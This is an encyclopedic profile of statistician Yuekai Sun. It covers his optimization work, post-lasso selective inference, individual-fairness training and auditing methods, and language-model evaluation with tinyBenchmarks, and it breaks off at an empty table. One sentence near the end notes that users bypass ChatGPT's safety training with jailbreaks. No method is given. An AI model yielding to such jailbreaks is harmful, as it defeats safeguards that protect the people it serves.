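# Yuekai Sun: career and research in statistics and trustworthy machine learning

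## Career, collaborators and early work on optimization and selective inference

Yuekai Sun is an associate professor of statistics at the University of Michigan. He began in numerical optimization and high-dimensional statistics (the study of data with many variables, often more than there are observations). He now works mainly on fairness in machine learning and on evaluating and aligning large language models. Sun writes on his research page that he aims to use statistics to improve "the reliability and safety of AI in the real world".

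Sun's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in computational and applied mathematics from Rice University in 2010 and a doctorate in computational and mathematical engineering from Stanford University in 2015. His doctoral thesis was "Regularization in high-dimensional statistics". His earliest papers, from his Rice years, concern friction on carpets of carbon nanotubes. After Stanford he spent a year at the University of California, Berkeley, as Neyman Visiting Assistant Professor. He joined Michigan in 2016 and received tenure in 2023.

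Since 2025 he has also been director of Michigan's master's program in data science, an academic collaborator at Meta, and a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops the K2 language models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still listed Michigan's statistics department as his affiliation in June 2026. Most of his grants come from the National Science Foundation, but OpenAI funded his theoretical work on how a strong model can learn from a weaker one.

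Sun's frequent collaborators on his early papers included three people at Stanford. He worked with Michael Saunders, a specialist in numerical optimization, on algorithms and on models of biochemical reaction networks, and with the statistician Jonathan Taylor on inference for sparse regression. Jason Lee, then a fellow doctoral student, was a co-author on both lines of work. Lee is now at Berkeley, and after a long gap he and Sun collaborated again on *LeanMarathon*, a system of language-model agents that translates proofs from research papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Zhang and colleagues ran it on two papers about problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it formalized all seven target theorems.

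At Michigan, Moulinath Banerjee has co-advised five of Sun's doctoral students, and Ya'acov Ritov has co-advised one. Sun has worked with Banerjee mostly on transfer learning, which uses data from one setting to improve results in another, and with Ritov mostly on how people change their behavior in response to a model's decisions. Sun's most frequent co-author is Mikhail Yurochkin, with 30 papers on Sun's list, two book chapters and a patent. Yurochkin earned his doctorate in statistics at Michigan, managed a research group at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and now leads work on training data at the MBZUAI institute. Their joint papers range from topic models to individual fairness and language model evaluation.

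### Proximal Newton-type methods

Fitting a statistical model usually means minimizing a function, and in high-dimensional problems the function often has corners. The standard case is the lasso, a linear regression that minimizes

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

over the coefficients β. Here y holds the responses, X holds the predictors, and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the fit doubles as a choice of variables. But the absolute value has no derivative at zero, and Newton's method, the classic fast algorithm for smooth functions, needs two derivatives.

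Lee, Sun and Saunders (2012), in *Proximal Newton-type methods for minimizing composite functions*, consider objectives of the form f(x) = g(x) + h(x), where g and h are both convex. g is smooth and typically measures how badly the model fits. h need not be smooth, but its proximal mapping, the point u that minimizes h(u) + ½‖u − x‖², must be easy to compute. The lasso penalty meets this condition because its proximal mapping moves each coordinate of x toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero.

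The older proximal gradient method replaces g at each step with a quadratic whose curvature is the same in every direction. Its steps are cheap, but it can need a great many of them when g is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. A proximal Newton-type method uses a matrix Hₖ that records the curvature of g around the current point xₖ, either the exact matrix of second derivatives or an approximation to it. It then finds the direction d that minimizes

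∇g(xₖ)ᵀd + ½dᵀHₖd + h(xₖ + d)

and moves to xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + tₖd, shortening the step tₖ until f falls by enough. Only g gives way to an approximation. The penalty h enters the subproblem unchanged, corners included.

The basic idea was not new. Lee and colleagues trace it to Fukushima and Mine in 1981, as does the later *A Globally Convergent Proximal Newton-Type Method in Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2020), and widely used programs such as glmnet and QUIC were already running special cases of it. The contribution was a general analysis of how fast such methods converge. Suppose that g is strongly convex with constant m (it curves upward by at least m in every direction) and that its first and second derivatives do not change too abruptly, with L₂ bounding the rate of change of the second. If Hₖ is the exact second-derivative matrix, then near the solution x\*

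‖xₖ₊₁ − x\*‖ ≤ (L₂/2m) ‖xₖ − x\*‖².

This is quadratic convergence. If the constant is 1, an error of 0.01 falls to at most 0.0001 after one step and 0.00000001 after two. With a suitable approximation in place of the exact matrix, convergence is still superlinear, meaning the ratio of each error to the previous one tends to zero.

These rates assume that the subproblem is solved exactly at every step, which is rarely practical because it usually needs its own iterative solver. Existing programs used rules of thumb to decide when to stop that inner solver. Lee and colleagues instead adapt a stopping rule from Newton methods for smooth functions. Their rule replaces the gradient with the composite gradient step, which is zero only at a minimizer. The inner solver stops once this quantity, computed for the quadratic model at the trial point, is at most ηₖ times its value for the true objective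 at xₖ. The tolerance ηₖ depends on how well the previous model predicted the composite gradient step at the point the algorithm then reached. If the prediction was good, ηₖ is small and the subproblem is solved accurately. If it was poor, ηₖ is larger, since there is little benefit in minimizing an inaccurate model precisely. Lee and colleagues prove that, with full steps (tₖ = 1) and a starting point close enough to the solution, the method converges linearly if ηₖ stays below a fixed bound and superlinearly under the adaptive rule.

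They tested the rule on two gene-expression data sets, estimating which genes remain correlated once the others are held fixed. Solving the subproblems exactly required the fewest evaluations of the objective, but the adaptive rule took the least time. Always stopping the inner solver after ten iterations gave only linear convergence. They also compared the method with two leading first-order algorithms, FISTA and SpaRSA, on penalized logistic regression. It clearly beat both on a dense data set of handwritten digits, where computing g takes most of the time, but barely beat SpaRSA on a large, sparse set of Reuters news stories, where g is relatively quick to compute.

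The theory assumes strong convexity, which rules out logistic regression with more variables than observations, because the loss is then flat in some directions. The assumption also failed in the gene-expression problem, but the method still converged superlinearly there, so it seems to work more widely than the theorems guarantee. For the lasso, the method with exact curvature gains nothing, because the squared-error loss is already quadratic and the subproblem is the same as the original problem.

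### Inference after the lasso

Suppose the lasso has kept four variables out of ten, and we want to test whether each of the four matters. Running an ordinary regression on those four with the same data gives p-values that are too small, because the lasso selected the variables partly for looking strong in that sample.

Suppose, for example, that a test statistic follows a standard normal distribution when there is no effect, and a researcher observes 2.0. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a value at least that large when there is no effect, is 0.023. Now suppose the researcher would have reported the statistic only if it exceeded 1.5. With no effect, that happens with probability 0.067, so the chance that a reported value is at least 2.0 is 0.023/0.067, or 0.34, and what looked like decent evidence of an effect is close to none.

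Selective inference is the branch of statistics that makes this correction, using tests and confidence intervals that stay valid when the same data were used to choose the hypothesis. The lasso's filter is far more complicated than "exceeds 1.5". Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013) worked out what it is in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, which appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2016. Both Yuekai Sun and Dennis L. Sun of California Polytechnic State University are authors of the article. Dennis Sun also wrote *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) with William Fithian and Taylor, so citations to "Fithian, Sun and Taylor" refer to him.

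The entries of the response vector y are independent and normally distributed, with unknown mean vector μ and known common variance σ². For a selected set of variables M, the target is the vector of coefficients that best approximates μ using only the variables in M. This target does not require the linear model to be true, but a variable's coefficient means something different in each model because it adjusts for the other variables present. Lee and colleagues seek an interval for each coefficient that covers its target value with probability 95% among data sets on which the lasso selects M. With such intervals, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their targets is also at most 5%.

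The argument starts from the conditions that any lasso solution must satisfy. Fix a candidate set M and a sign, plus or minus, for each of its coefficients. The nonzero coefficients are then given by

(X_MᵀX_M)⁻¹(X_Mᵀy − λs),

where X_M holds the selected columns of X and s the signs. This expression is linear in y, apart from a constant. The lasso returns exactly this set with exactly these signs when two things hold. Each computed coefficient must have the sign assigned to it, which gives one linear inequality in y per selected variable. And each excluded variable must have an inner product with the residuals between −λ and λ, which gives two more inequalities per excluded variable. Stacked together they read Ay ≤ b, where A and b depend on X, λ, M and the signs but not on y. Geometrically, the lasso cuts the space of possible responses into polyhedra, one for each combination of variables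 and signs. With a single predictor x of unit length, the event "selected with a positive sign" shrinks to xᵀy > λ, which is the filter of the illustration.

The second half of the argument reduces the many inequalities in Ay ≤ b to two. Each coefficient estimate in the selected model is a weighted sum of the responses, ηᵀy for some fixed vector η. The response vector y can be split into a piece that depends only on ηᵀy and a remainder z. Because y is normal, with independent entries of equal variance, z is independent of ηᵀy. If z is held fixed while ηᵀy varies, y moves along a straight line, and the part of that line inside the polyhedron Ay ≤ b is a single segment. The inequalities therefore restrict ηᵀy to lie between a lower limit V⁻ and an upper limit V⁺, either of which may be infinite, and both can be computed from z alone. Without selection, ηᵀy would be normal. Given the selection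 and z, it has the same normal distribution truncated at V⁻ and V⁺.

The cumulative distribution function of the truncated normal, with the true coefficient as its mean, is evaluated at the observed estimate, and the result is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A 95% confidence interval consists of every value of the coefficient that, when used as the mean, gives a result between 0.025 and 0.975.

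Unusually for high-dimensional statistics, the guarantee is exact at any sample size and does not require the true model to be sparse. It does require normal noise with a variance that is known or well estimated, and estimating the variance is hard when there are more variables than observations. The derivation also treats λ as fixed. Tuning λ by cross-validation on the same responses adds a selection step that the inequalities Ay ≤ b do not describe.

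Lee and colleagues applied the method to a standard diabetes data set, where the lasso kept four variables: body mass index, blood pressure and two blood serum measurements. For the strong effects, the corrected intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones, but one of the serum measurements was significant by the ordinary interval and not by the corrected one. Splitting the data, using one half to select variables and the other for inference, is also valid, but it gave intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

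The approach spread quickly beyond the lasso. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014) showed in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* that forward stepwise regression, which adds variables one at a time, and the related least angle regression also select variables through polyhedral constraints. They released the tests as an R package, selectiveInference.

### The width of the intervals

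The main criticism of the method is that its intervals can be very long. In the illustration, an observation of 2.0 gives a 95% interval for the mean from 0.04 to 3.96 if the filter is ignored. Allowing for the filter, the interval runs from about −5.5 to 3.8, more than twice as long. It is this long because an observation just past the threshold is compatible with a wide range of negative means, since under any of them a value that passes the filter would probably land just past the threshold. For an observation of 4.0, the correction barely changes the interval, which runs from about 1.9 to 6.0 instead of 2.0 to 6.0.

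Lee and colleagues reported this behavior themselves and found the widest intervals on variables that were pure noise. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that the version of the interval that conditions on both the selected variables and their signs has infinite expected length, whatever the true μ. This happens whenever the truncation region is bounded on at least one side. Many of the intervals are still short, but far out in the tail, the length that one interval in a thousand exceeds is about ten times the length that one in a hundred exceeds. None of this affects coverage, so the objection is to the usefulness of the intervals and not to the validity of the theorem.

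The original article proposed one remedy, conditioning on the selected variables alone. Conditioning on their signs as well discards information that the inference could use. Without the signs, the truncation region becomes a union of segments, one for each possible sign pattern, and the intervals generally get shorter. In the illustration, this would mean reporting any value above 1.5 or below −1.5. By a bound of Kivaranovic and Leeb, the interval could then never be longer than 6.92, whereas the one-sided filter allows any length. But leaving out the signs requires more computation, because k selected variables have 2ᵏ sign patterns, about a thousand for ten variables and a million for twenty. The expected length was also typically still infinite in Kivaranovic and Leeb's simulations unless the lasso kept almost all of the variables or almost none.

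The more effective remedy is to add noise at the selection step. The analyst runs the lasso on a perturbed response, or on part of the data (a variant called data carving), and then uses all of the data for inference, conditional on the result of that selection. The noise removes the sharp selection threshold near the observed estimate, so an estimate that barely passed selection no longer produces a huge interval. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) that both variants, combined with the polyhedral method, give intervals of bounded length. However, the noise makes the selection somewhat worse, and two analysts who perturb the response in the same data can select different variables.

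With randomization, the simple formula also no longer applies, because averaging over the added noise does not leave a simple truncated normal distribution. Much of the later work has gone into restoring that convenience. *Exact Selective Inference with Randomization* (2022) gives a closed-form statistic for the randomized lasso, with narrower intervals than the 2016 method. *An Exact Sampler for Inference after Polyhedral Model Selection* (2023) gives a faster sampling scheme that uses one batch of draws to build the intervals for all selected variables.

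The set-up of the illustration, which statisticians call the file drawer problem, still serves as a test case. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) uses it to compare four kinds of 95% interval. When the true effect is large, the interval without randomization and two of the randomized ones, including data carving, are 3.92 units long, the same as an interval that ignores selection. Data thinning, which discards everything used for selection, gives an interval 5.54 units long at any effect size. When the true effect is near zero, the randomized intervals are much shorter than the one without randomization, which can still be very wide.

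## Individual fairness and learning under distribution shift

Sun's first paper on fairness, a 2017 technical report with Ritov and Ruofei Zhao, dealt with parity between groups. From 2019 he worked mostly with Yurochkin on individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar individuals similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave this idea its mathematical form in 2011. By their definition, a model h is individually fair if every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ satisfies

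d_y(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ L · d_x(x₁, x₂).

The left side is the difference between the two outputs. On the right, L is a constant and d_x is the fair metric, a distance between individuals that leaves out differences which should not affect the decision. If two résumés differ only in the applicant's name, their fair distance is zero and the model must give them the same score.

Group fairness compares averages across groups. One version requires a bank to approve loans at the same rate in every ethnic group. This is easy to check, but the bank could comply by approving the best applicants from one group and picking at random from another. Individual fairness rules this out, provided that someone can say which applicants are similar.

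On his research page, Sun writes that others had dismissed individual fairness as impractical because many tasks had no similarity metric and no practical algorithm existed for training individually fair models. The second reason needs qualifying, since Rothblum and Yona's *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018) had already presented polynomial-time algorithms for linear and logistic predictors, under a relaxed definition that tolerates a small share of violations. The methods of Sun and his co-authors, which are included in IBM's open fairness toolkit, AIF360, also apply to neural networks.

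### Learning a fair metric

The metrics in this work have the form

d_x(x₁, x₂)² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ Σ (x₁ − x₂),

where the matrix Σ sets how much each direction of difference counts. Take two applicants with features (3, 1) and (3, −1), and suppose that the second feature is a sensitive direction, one that should not matter. Σ then gives the first feature weight 1 and the second weight 0, so the fair distance between the applicants is 0. A linear score with weights (1, 0.4) gives them 3.4 and 2.6. The outputs differ by 0.8, and no value of L makes that acceptable when the distance is zero.

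In real data, the sensitive directions rarely correspond to a single column. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed two ways to estimate Σ. Both start from an embedding of each input, a list of numbers that represents it.

FACE takes groups of examples that people consider comparable, such as a list of first names. It models each embedding as the sum of a sensitive part, a relevant part and noise. The relevant parts are nearly the same within a comparable group, so subtracting the group average removes most of the relevant part from each embedding. What remains varies mainly in the sensitive directions. FACE finds the few directions with the most variation and returns the Σ that gives those directions zero weight.

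EXPLORE takes pairs of examples that a person has labeled as comparable or not. It models the probability that a pair is judged comparable as 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the squared fair distance. This probability is 1 when d is 0 and about 0.24 when d is 2. EXPLORE returns the Σ that makes the recorded judgments most likely.

FACE uses large groups more efficiently, but it is less accurate if their members also differ in relevant ways. Mukherjee and colleagues bound its error by two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. The other depends on the ratio of sensitive variation to all other variation within the groups, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. If the ratio is 11 to 1, this term is 0.1. EXPLORE is less efficient but handles inconsistent data better.

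They tried both methods on word embeddings, using popular baby names from New York City as the comparable group. Under the ordinary distance, the embeddings linked European-American names with pleasant words more than African-American names, and male names with careers more than female names. Of seven tests for unwanted associations like these, five were no longer statistically significant under either learned metric (FACE with 50 sensitive directions), while harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained. Neither method removed the link between mathematics and male terms, perhaps because a list of names contains little information about words like "he" and "she".

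### Auditing a model

Once there is a metric, an auditor can look for violations. The model for this is the correspondence study, in which economists send employers identical résumés under different names. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned it into an optimization problem. For each example xᵢ with true label yᵢ, the auditor searches for the input x that maximizes

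ℓ((x, yᵢ), h) − λ d_x(x, xᵢ)².

Here ℓ is the model's loss, which is large when the prediction is far from the label, and λ sets the penalty on fair distance. The algorithm adjusts λ to keep the average squared distance moved within a small limit ε. In the example above, moving along the second feature adds no fair distance. If the applicant at (3, 1) is in fact qualified, the search moves to (3, −1), where the score is 0.8 lower. The output is a list of such pairs, which shows where the model is unfair and by how much.

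A thorough search will find some increase in loss for any flexible model, so the auditor also needs to know how large an increase is acceptable. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, introduced statistical tools for detecting and locating violations. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) added a hypothesis test based on the ratio of each example's loss after the search to its loss before, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a ratio of 2.5. The test rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair when the average ratio exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than chance would explain. It loses power when the original losses are close to zero, because the ratios become erratic.

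### Training with SenSR and SenSeI

Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR), the training method of Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, runs the audit inside the training loop. At each step it draws a batch of examples, finds the worst comparable input for each, updates λ, and then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on those inputs. This resembles adversarial training, which makes image classifiers robust to tiny changes in the pixels, but SenSR uses the fair metric to determine which changes count as small.

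The main experiment used the Adult data set, a standard benchmark of about 45,000 people, where the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The sensitive directions were gender, race, and the combination of other features that best predicts gender, which was included because those features can still act as proxies after the gender column is deleted. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small neural network on ten random splits of the data and compared SenSR with four alternatives: ordinary training, projection (removing the sensitive directions from the data before training), and two methods that aim to reduce gaps between groups. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) later added its own method to the comparison.

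| Method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| CoCL | 79.0% | – | – | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 | 0.055 |
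| SenSeI | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 0.043 | 0.054 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on high and low earners. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when "husband" becomes "wife" or the reverse. The next column gives the same share for changes to gender and race. The gaps measure how much the rate of correct predictions differs between groups.

SenSR raised spouse consistency by almost nine points but lowered accuracy by four. Projection stopped recorded gender and race from affecting the model's predictions with almost no loss of accuracy, but it barely improved spouse consistency. Adversarial debiasing more than halved the gender gap but scored worse than ordinary training on both consistency measures, so improving group fairness does not necessarily improve individual fairness.

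SenSR has a drawback that Sensitive Set Invariance (SenSeI) removes. Because SenSR compares each output with the true label, it mixes fairness with accuracy. SenSeI compares the model's outputs with each other. It minimizes

L(h) + ρR(h),

where L(h) is the ordinary loss and R(h) is the largest average difference in output that anyone can produce by moving inputs an average fair distance of at most ε. A model that gives everyone the same score has R(h) = 0, however useless it is. The constant ρ sets the trade-off between the two goals.

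Both methods control averages, so neither enforces Dwork's condition for every pair. Yurochkin and Sun show that if R(h) is at most δ, then at most a fraction δ/τ of people have a counterpart within distance ε whose output differs from theirs by τ or more. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, up to a tenth of the population could still face a gap of 0.1 or more.

### Correcting a finished model

Retraining a large model can be expensive or impossible. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, start from a model's outputs ŷ and a graph in which each node is a person and each edge has a weight Wᵢⱼ that is large when persons i and j are similar. The weights can come from a fair metric or directly from human judgments. The corrected outputs f minimize

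Σᵢ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

The first sum keeps the new outputs near the old ones, and the second pulls the outputs for similar people together. For the two applicants with scores 3.4 and 2.6, connected by an edge of weight 1, the solution keeps their average at 3.0 and divides the gap by 1 + 2λ. With λ = 1 the scores become about 3.13 and 2.87, and with λ = 10 about 3.02 and 2.98.

An alternative is to impose Dwork's inequality on all pairs. On a set of 757 words and names, this took seven minutes, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the graph method, and it lost more accuracy because it also constrained dissimilar pairs.

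Petersen and colleagues then applied the graph method, called GLIF, to classifiers built on the language model BERT. One task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography, using the Bios data set of about 400,000 biographies. A prediction counts as consistent if swapping the names and gender pronouns doesn't change it. The other task was to flag toxic comments. There, a prediction counts as consistent only if it stays the same whichever of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "muslim", the researchers substitute.

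| Method | Bios accuracy | Bios consistency | Toxicity accuracy | Toxicity consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| GLIF | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |

GLIF gave the most consistent predictions on both tasks, but it lowered balanced accuracy by 1.6 points on one and 0.6 on the other. The comparison with SenSeI is not quite even, because GLIF uses the whole unlabeled test set to make its corrections. A person's corrected score therefore depends on who else is in that set.

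### The choice of metric

All of these tools take the metric as given, so a model that passes every audit is only as fair as that metric. The philosopher Will Fleisher examined the definition of individual fairness in "What's fair about individual fairness?" (2021), which Petersen and colleagues cite when they acknowledge that the definition has drawbacks. Deciding that two applicants are comparable involves a moral judgment about which differences matter, and the algorithms cannot make that judgment.

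*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) points out that people's judgments of similarity may not fit any metric, because they can violate the triangle inequality (if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C). A metric as simple as one defined by a single matrix Σ is even less likely to fit. Instead of using a metric, the paper has a person flag unfair decisions as they occur.

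The best reply comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who assume that in many applications people agree about fairness more than they disagree. They aim to encode the agreed part, so that training can at least remove the biases that everyone recognizes. This is reasonable for names in a sentiment classifier but less convincing for income or criminal justice. In one of their experiments, for example, they learned a metric for the Adult data by counting a man and a woman as comparable if both fell in the same income bracket, so any past discrimination that affected those incomes also shaped the metric.

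The guarantee for SenSR includes a term for the mismatch between the learned metric and the true one, and extra training data does not shrink that term unless the metric improves. A metric can also be too narrow. In a sentiment experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues built one version of the metric from the same 94 names that they used for testing. The sentiment gap between typically white and typically African-American names fell from 7.01 to 0.11, but the gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence with "Mexican" fell only from 4.10 to 1.11. They called this "fairness over-fitting". A metric learned from a larger, general list of baby names left a slightly bigger gap on the test names, 0.30, and a much smaller one on the restaurant sentences, 0.23.

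Other researchers have tried to get better judgments or to need fewer of them. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2019) explored learning a metric from ratings of single defendants, since records of such ratings are easier to find than comparisons of pairs. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses networks where only some similar pairs are known, and extends the fairness constraint from those pairs to others.

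### Fairness and performance on unfamiliar data

Sun argues that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy suggested by the Adult results is often an artifact of testing on data that resembles the training data, and that "alignment can improve (out-of-distribution) performance". He uses "alignment" broadly, to cover making models fair, safe or transparent. He attributes many biases to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, if women are rare among the attorneys in the training set, a model may learn to treat male pronouns as evidence of being an attorney, and it will then do worse wherever female attorneys are common.

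*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of when this works. It studies risk parity, a group criterion that requires the same average loss in every group. It assumes that only the mix of groups changes between training and use, while each model's loss within a group stays the same.

Suppose ordinary training gives a loss of 0.10 on the majority and 0.30 on the minority, and training with risk parity gives 0.18 on both. If the majority makes up 90% of the people the model is used on, the ordinary model has the lower average loss, at 0.12. If the groups are the same size, its average loss rises to 0.20 and the fair model is better. The two models perform equally well when the majority's share is (0.30 − 0.18)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 60%. Enforcing fairness therefore lowers the average loss only if the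 minority makes up enough of the people the model is used on, and its being underrepresented in the training data does not guarantee that.

Under stronger conditions, the fair model is the best possible model for the new population, however skewed the training data were. One necessary condition is that the best model for that population satisfies the fairness criterion. For criteria that compare groups separately within each outcome, this is sufficient if each outcome is also as common in training as in use.

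Maity and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. When they rebalanced the test set so that four groups defined by gender and race were equally large, fair training raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2%. On the original test set, it lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.0%. The result fits the theory, though the researchers constructed the balanced population to meet the theory's conditions.

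Earlier studies had found that very large models, with more than enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, can do worse on minority groups because they pick up spurious correlations. But *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), which Sun and his co-authors published in a journal in 2025, finds that extra parameters generally improve minority performance or leave it stable in a regression model with two groups. The paper also proves that discarding part of the majority data helps the minority when the model is large.

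*Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding result for individual fairness. It assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the average outcome for any given input does not. Up to constants, it bounds a fair model's error on the new data by the sum of three terms: the model's error on the old data, its remaining unfairness, and the unfairness of the true relationship between inputs and outcomes. Whether enforcing fairness helps depends on the third term. If comparable people have the same expected outcome, enforcing fairness gives the model correct information that the training data lacked, but otherwise it pushes the model away from the true relationship.

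This would explain the contrast between the experiments. A biography describes the same occupation whatever the pronouns, and SenSeI made the Bios classifier more consistent with almost no loss of accuracy. In the Adult data, 31% of men but only 11% of women earn over $50,000. A model that is not allowed to use gender or its proxies loses some accuracy in reproducing those figures.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the prediction on Bios by measuring, for each occupation, the model's accuracy on the gender it classified less accurately. Averaged across occupations, this accuracy was 77.9% for ordinary training and 80.2% for both SenSR and SenSeI. GLIF scored 77.6%, no better than ordinary training, even though the theory covers it.

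### When people respond to the decision rule

In performative prediction, a model changes the population it makes predictions about. For example, a lender's rule affects how people manage their credit, and a hiring rule affects which skills they acquire. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) use this effect to avoid a well-known impossibility result about group fairness.

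Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are productive workers, compared with 30 of 100 in group D, and an employer hires 80% of the productive applicants and 20% of the unproductive ones in each group. The error rates are equal, but 48 of the 56 people hired from A are productive (86%), compared with 24 of the 38 hired from D (63%). Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a rule cannot equalize both the error rates and the share of hires who are productive unless its predictions are perfect or the groups are equally productive to begin with.

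Somerstep and colleagues argue that the second exception is relevant because an employer can, in the long run, partly influence how productive applicants are. Researchers usually dismiss this exception because they assume the employer has no such influence. In the paper's main example, workers decide how much to invest in their skills by weighing the cost, which may be higher in one group, against the wage and their chance of being hired. The employer sets a hiring threshold for each group, anticipating how workers will respond. If the employer has enough flexibility, it can choose a policy that makes both groups equally productive, and the fairness criteria then no longer conflict.

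The conditions are demanding. The rule must be able to use group membership, workers must respond by becoming more productive rather than gaming the assessment, and the employer must know how they will respond. The analysis also covers only the eventual steady state, so it offers no protection to workers who apply before then. It shows that several kinds of fairness can coexist, not that fairness improves accuracy. Two of the 2025 papers on Sun's list, *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* and *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, address how to estimate people's responses from data.

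## Evaluating language models, and his stated views on AI risk

On his research page, Sun cites work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for the prediction that AI "will exceed human capabilities in the near future". He writes that AI systems still behave in unexpected ways, which makes them unreliable and "potentially dangerous in the hands of malicious actors". He presents research on alignment and evaluation as a way to anticipate and manage the risks. He does not argue for the prediction or give his own timeline, and he takes no position on the page on regulation or human extinction.

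Sun gives the example of genetic risk scores for disease, which are many times less accurate for people who are not European because most participants in the underlying studies were European. He also notes that word embeddings reproduce gender stereotypes, and that users can get around ChatGPT's safety training with adversarial prompts, or "jailbreaks". He attributes such safety failures, like many biases, to distribution shift. He calls the poor understanding of these shifts a "technical debt" that makes risks harder to foresee.

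### Estimating a score from 100 questions

Researchers have to test a language model before they can anticipate what it will do, and testing takes a lot of computing time. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions. Running a single model on HELM, a larger collection of tests, took over 4,000 GPU hours, and developers often repeat such evaluations many times during training.

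The obvious way to save money is to ask 100 randomly chosen questions. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its score on them is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, and the score is off by about 3.7 points on average. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced this error by using earlier models' answers to the same questions. Felipe Maia Polo is one of Sun and Banerjee's joint doctoral students, and Sun and Yurochkin are co-authors of the paper.

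The method relies on item response theory, a statistical model that test designers use for exams such as the SAT. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question its own difficulty and discrimination. Here the test-takers are language models, and the probability that model l answers question i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢᵀθₗ + βᵢ)).

θₗ is a list of the model's abilities, αᵢ sets how strongly the question depends on each of them, and a larger βᵢ makes the question harder. Take a question that depends on one ability, with α = 1 and β = 1. A model with ability 2 has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance. If α and β are both 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the question separates the two models better.

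Maia Polo and colleagues collected the answers of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that combines MMLU with five other tests, and fitted the formula to three quarters of the models. They grouped each test's questions into 100 clusters, so that questions in the same cluster had similar α and β, and kept the question nearest each cluster's center as an "anchor point". They weighted each anchor point by its cluster's share of the test's questions. The simplest estimate of a new model's score is its weighted accuracy on the anchor points.

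They also tried clustering questions by which earlier models had answered them correctly. That version did noticeably worse on 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology or finance, while the error of the item response version rose only slightly.

A second estimator, p-IRT, also covers the questions the new model never answered. It uses the 100 answers to estimate the model's abilities, with α and β held fixed, and then uses the formula to calculate the model's chance of answering each remaining question correctly. p-IRT averages the real answers and the predicted chances over the whole test. On MMLU, the real answers make up only 0.7% of this average. The estimate varies little with the choice of questions, but if the formula describes the new model badly, asking more questions doesn't remove the error.

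The recommended estimator, gp-IRT, is a compromise:

λ × (anchor-point estimate) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT estimate), with λ = b² / (σ²/4n + b²).

Here b is the typical error of p-IRT on earlier models, σ² is the variance of a single answer and n is the number of questions asked. The 4 comes from the rule of thumb that anchor points halve the standard error of a random sample. If p-IRT is typically wrong by 2 percentage points and accuracy is around 70%, the anchor points get a weight of 0.43 with 100 questions and 0.75 with 400.

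The documentation of the *tinyBenchmarks* software lists these average errors, in percentage points, for 100 questions per test:

| Test | Subject | Anchor points | p-IRT | gp-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
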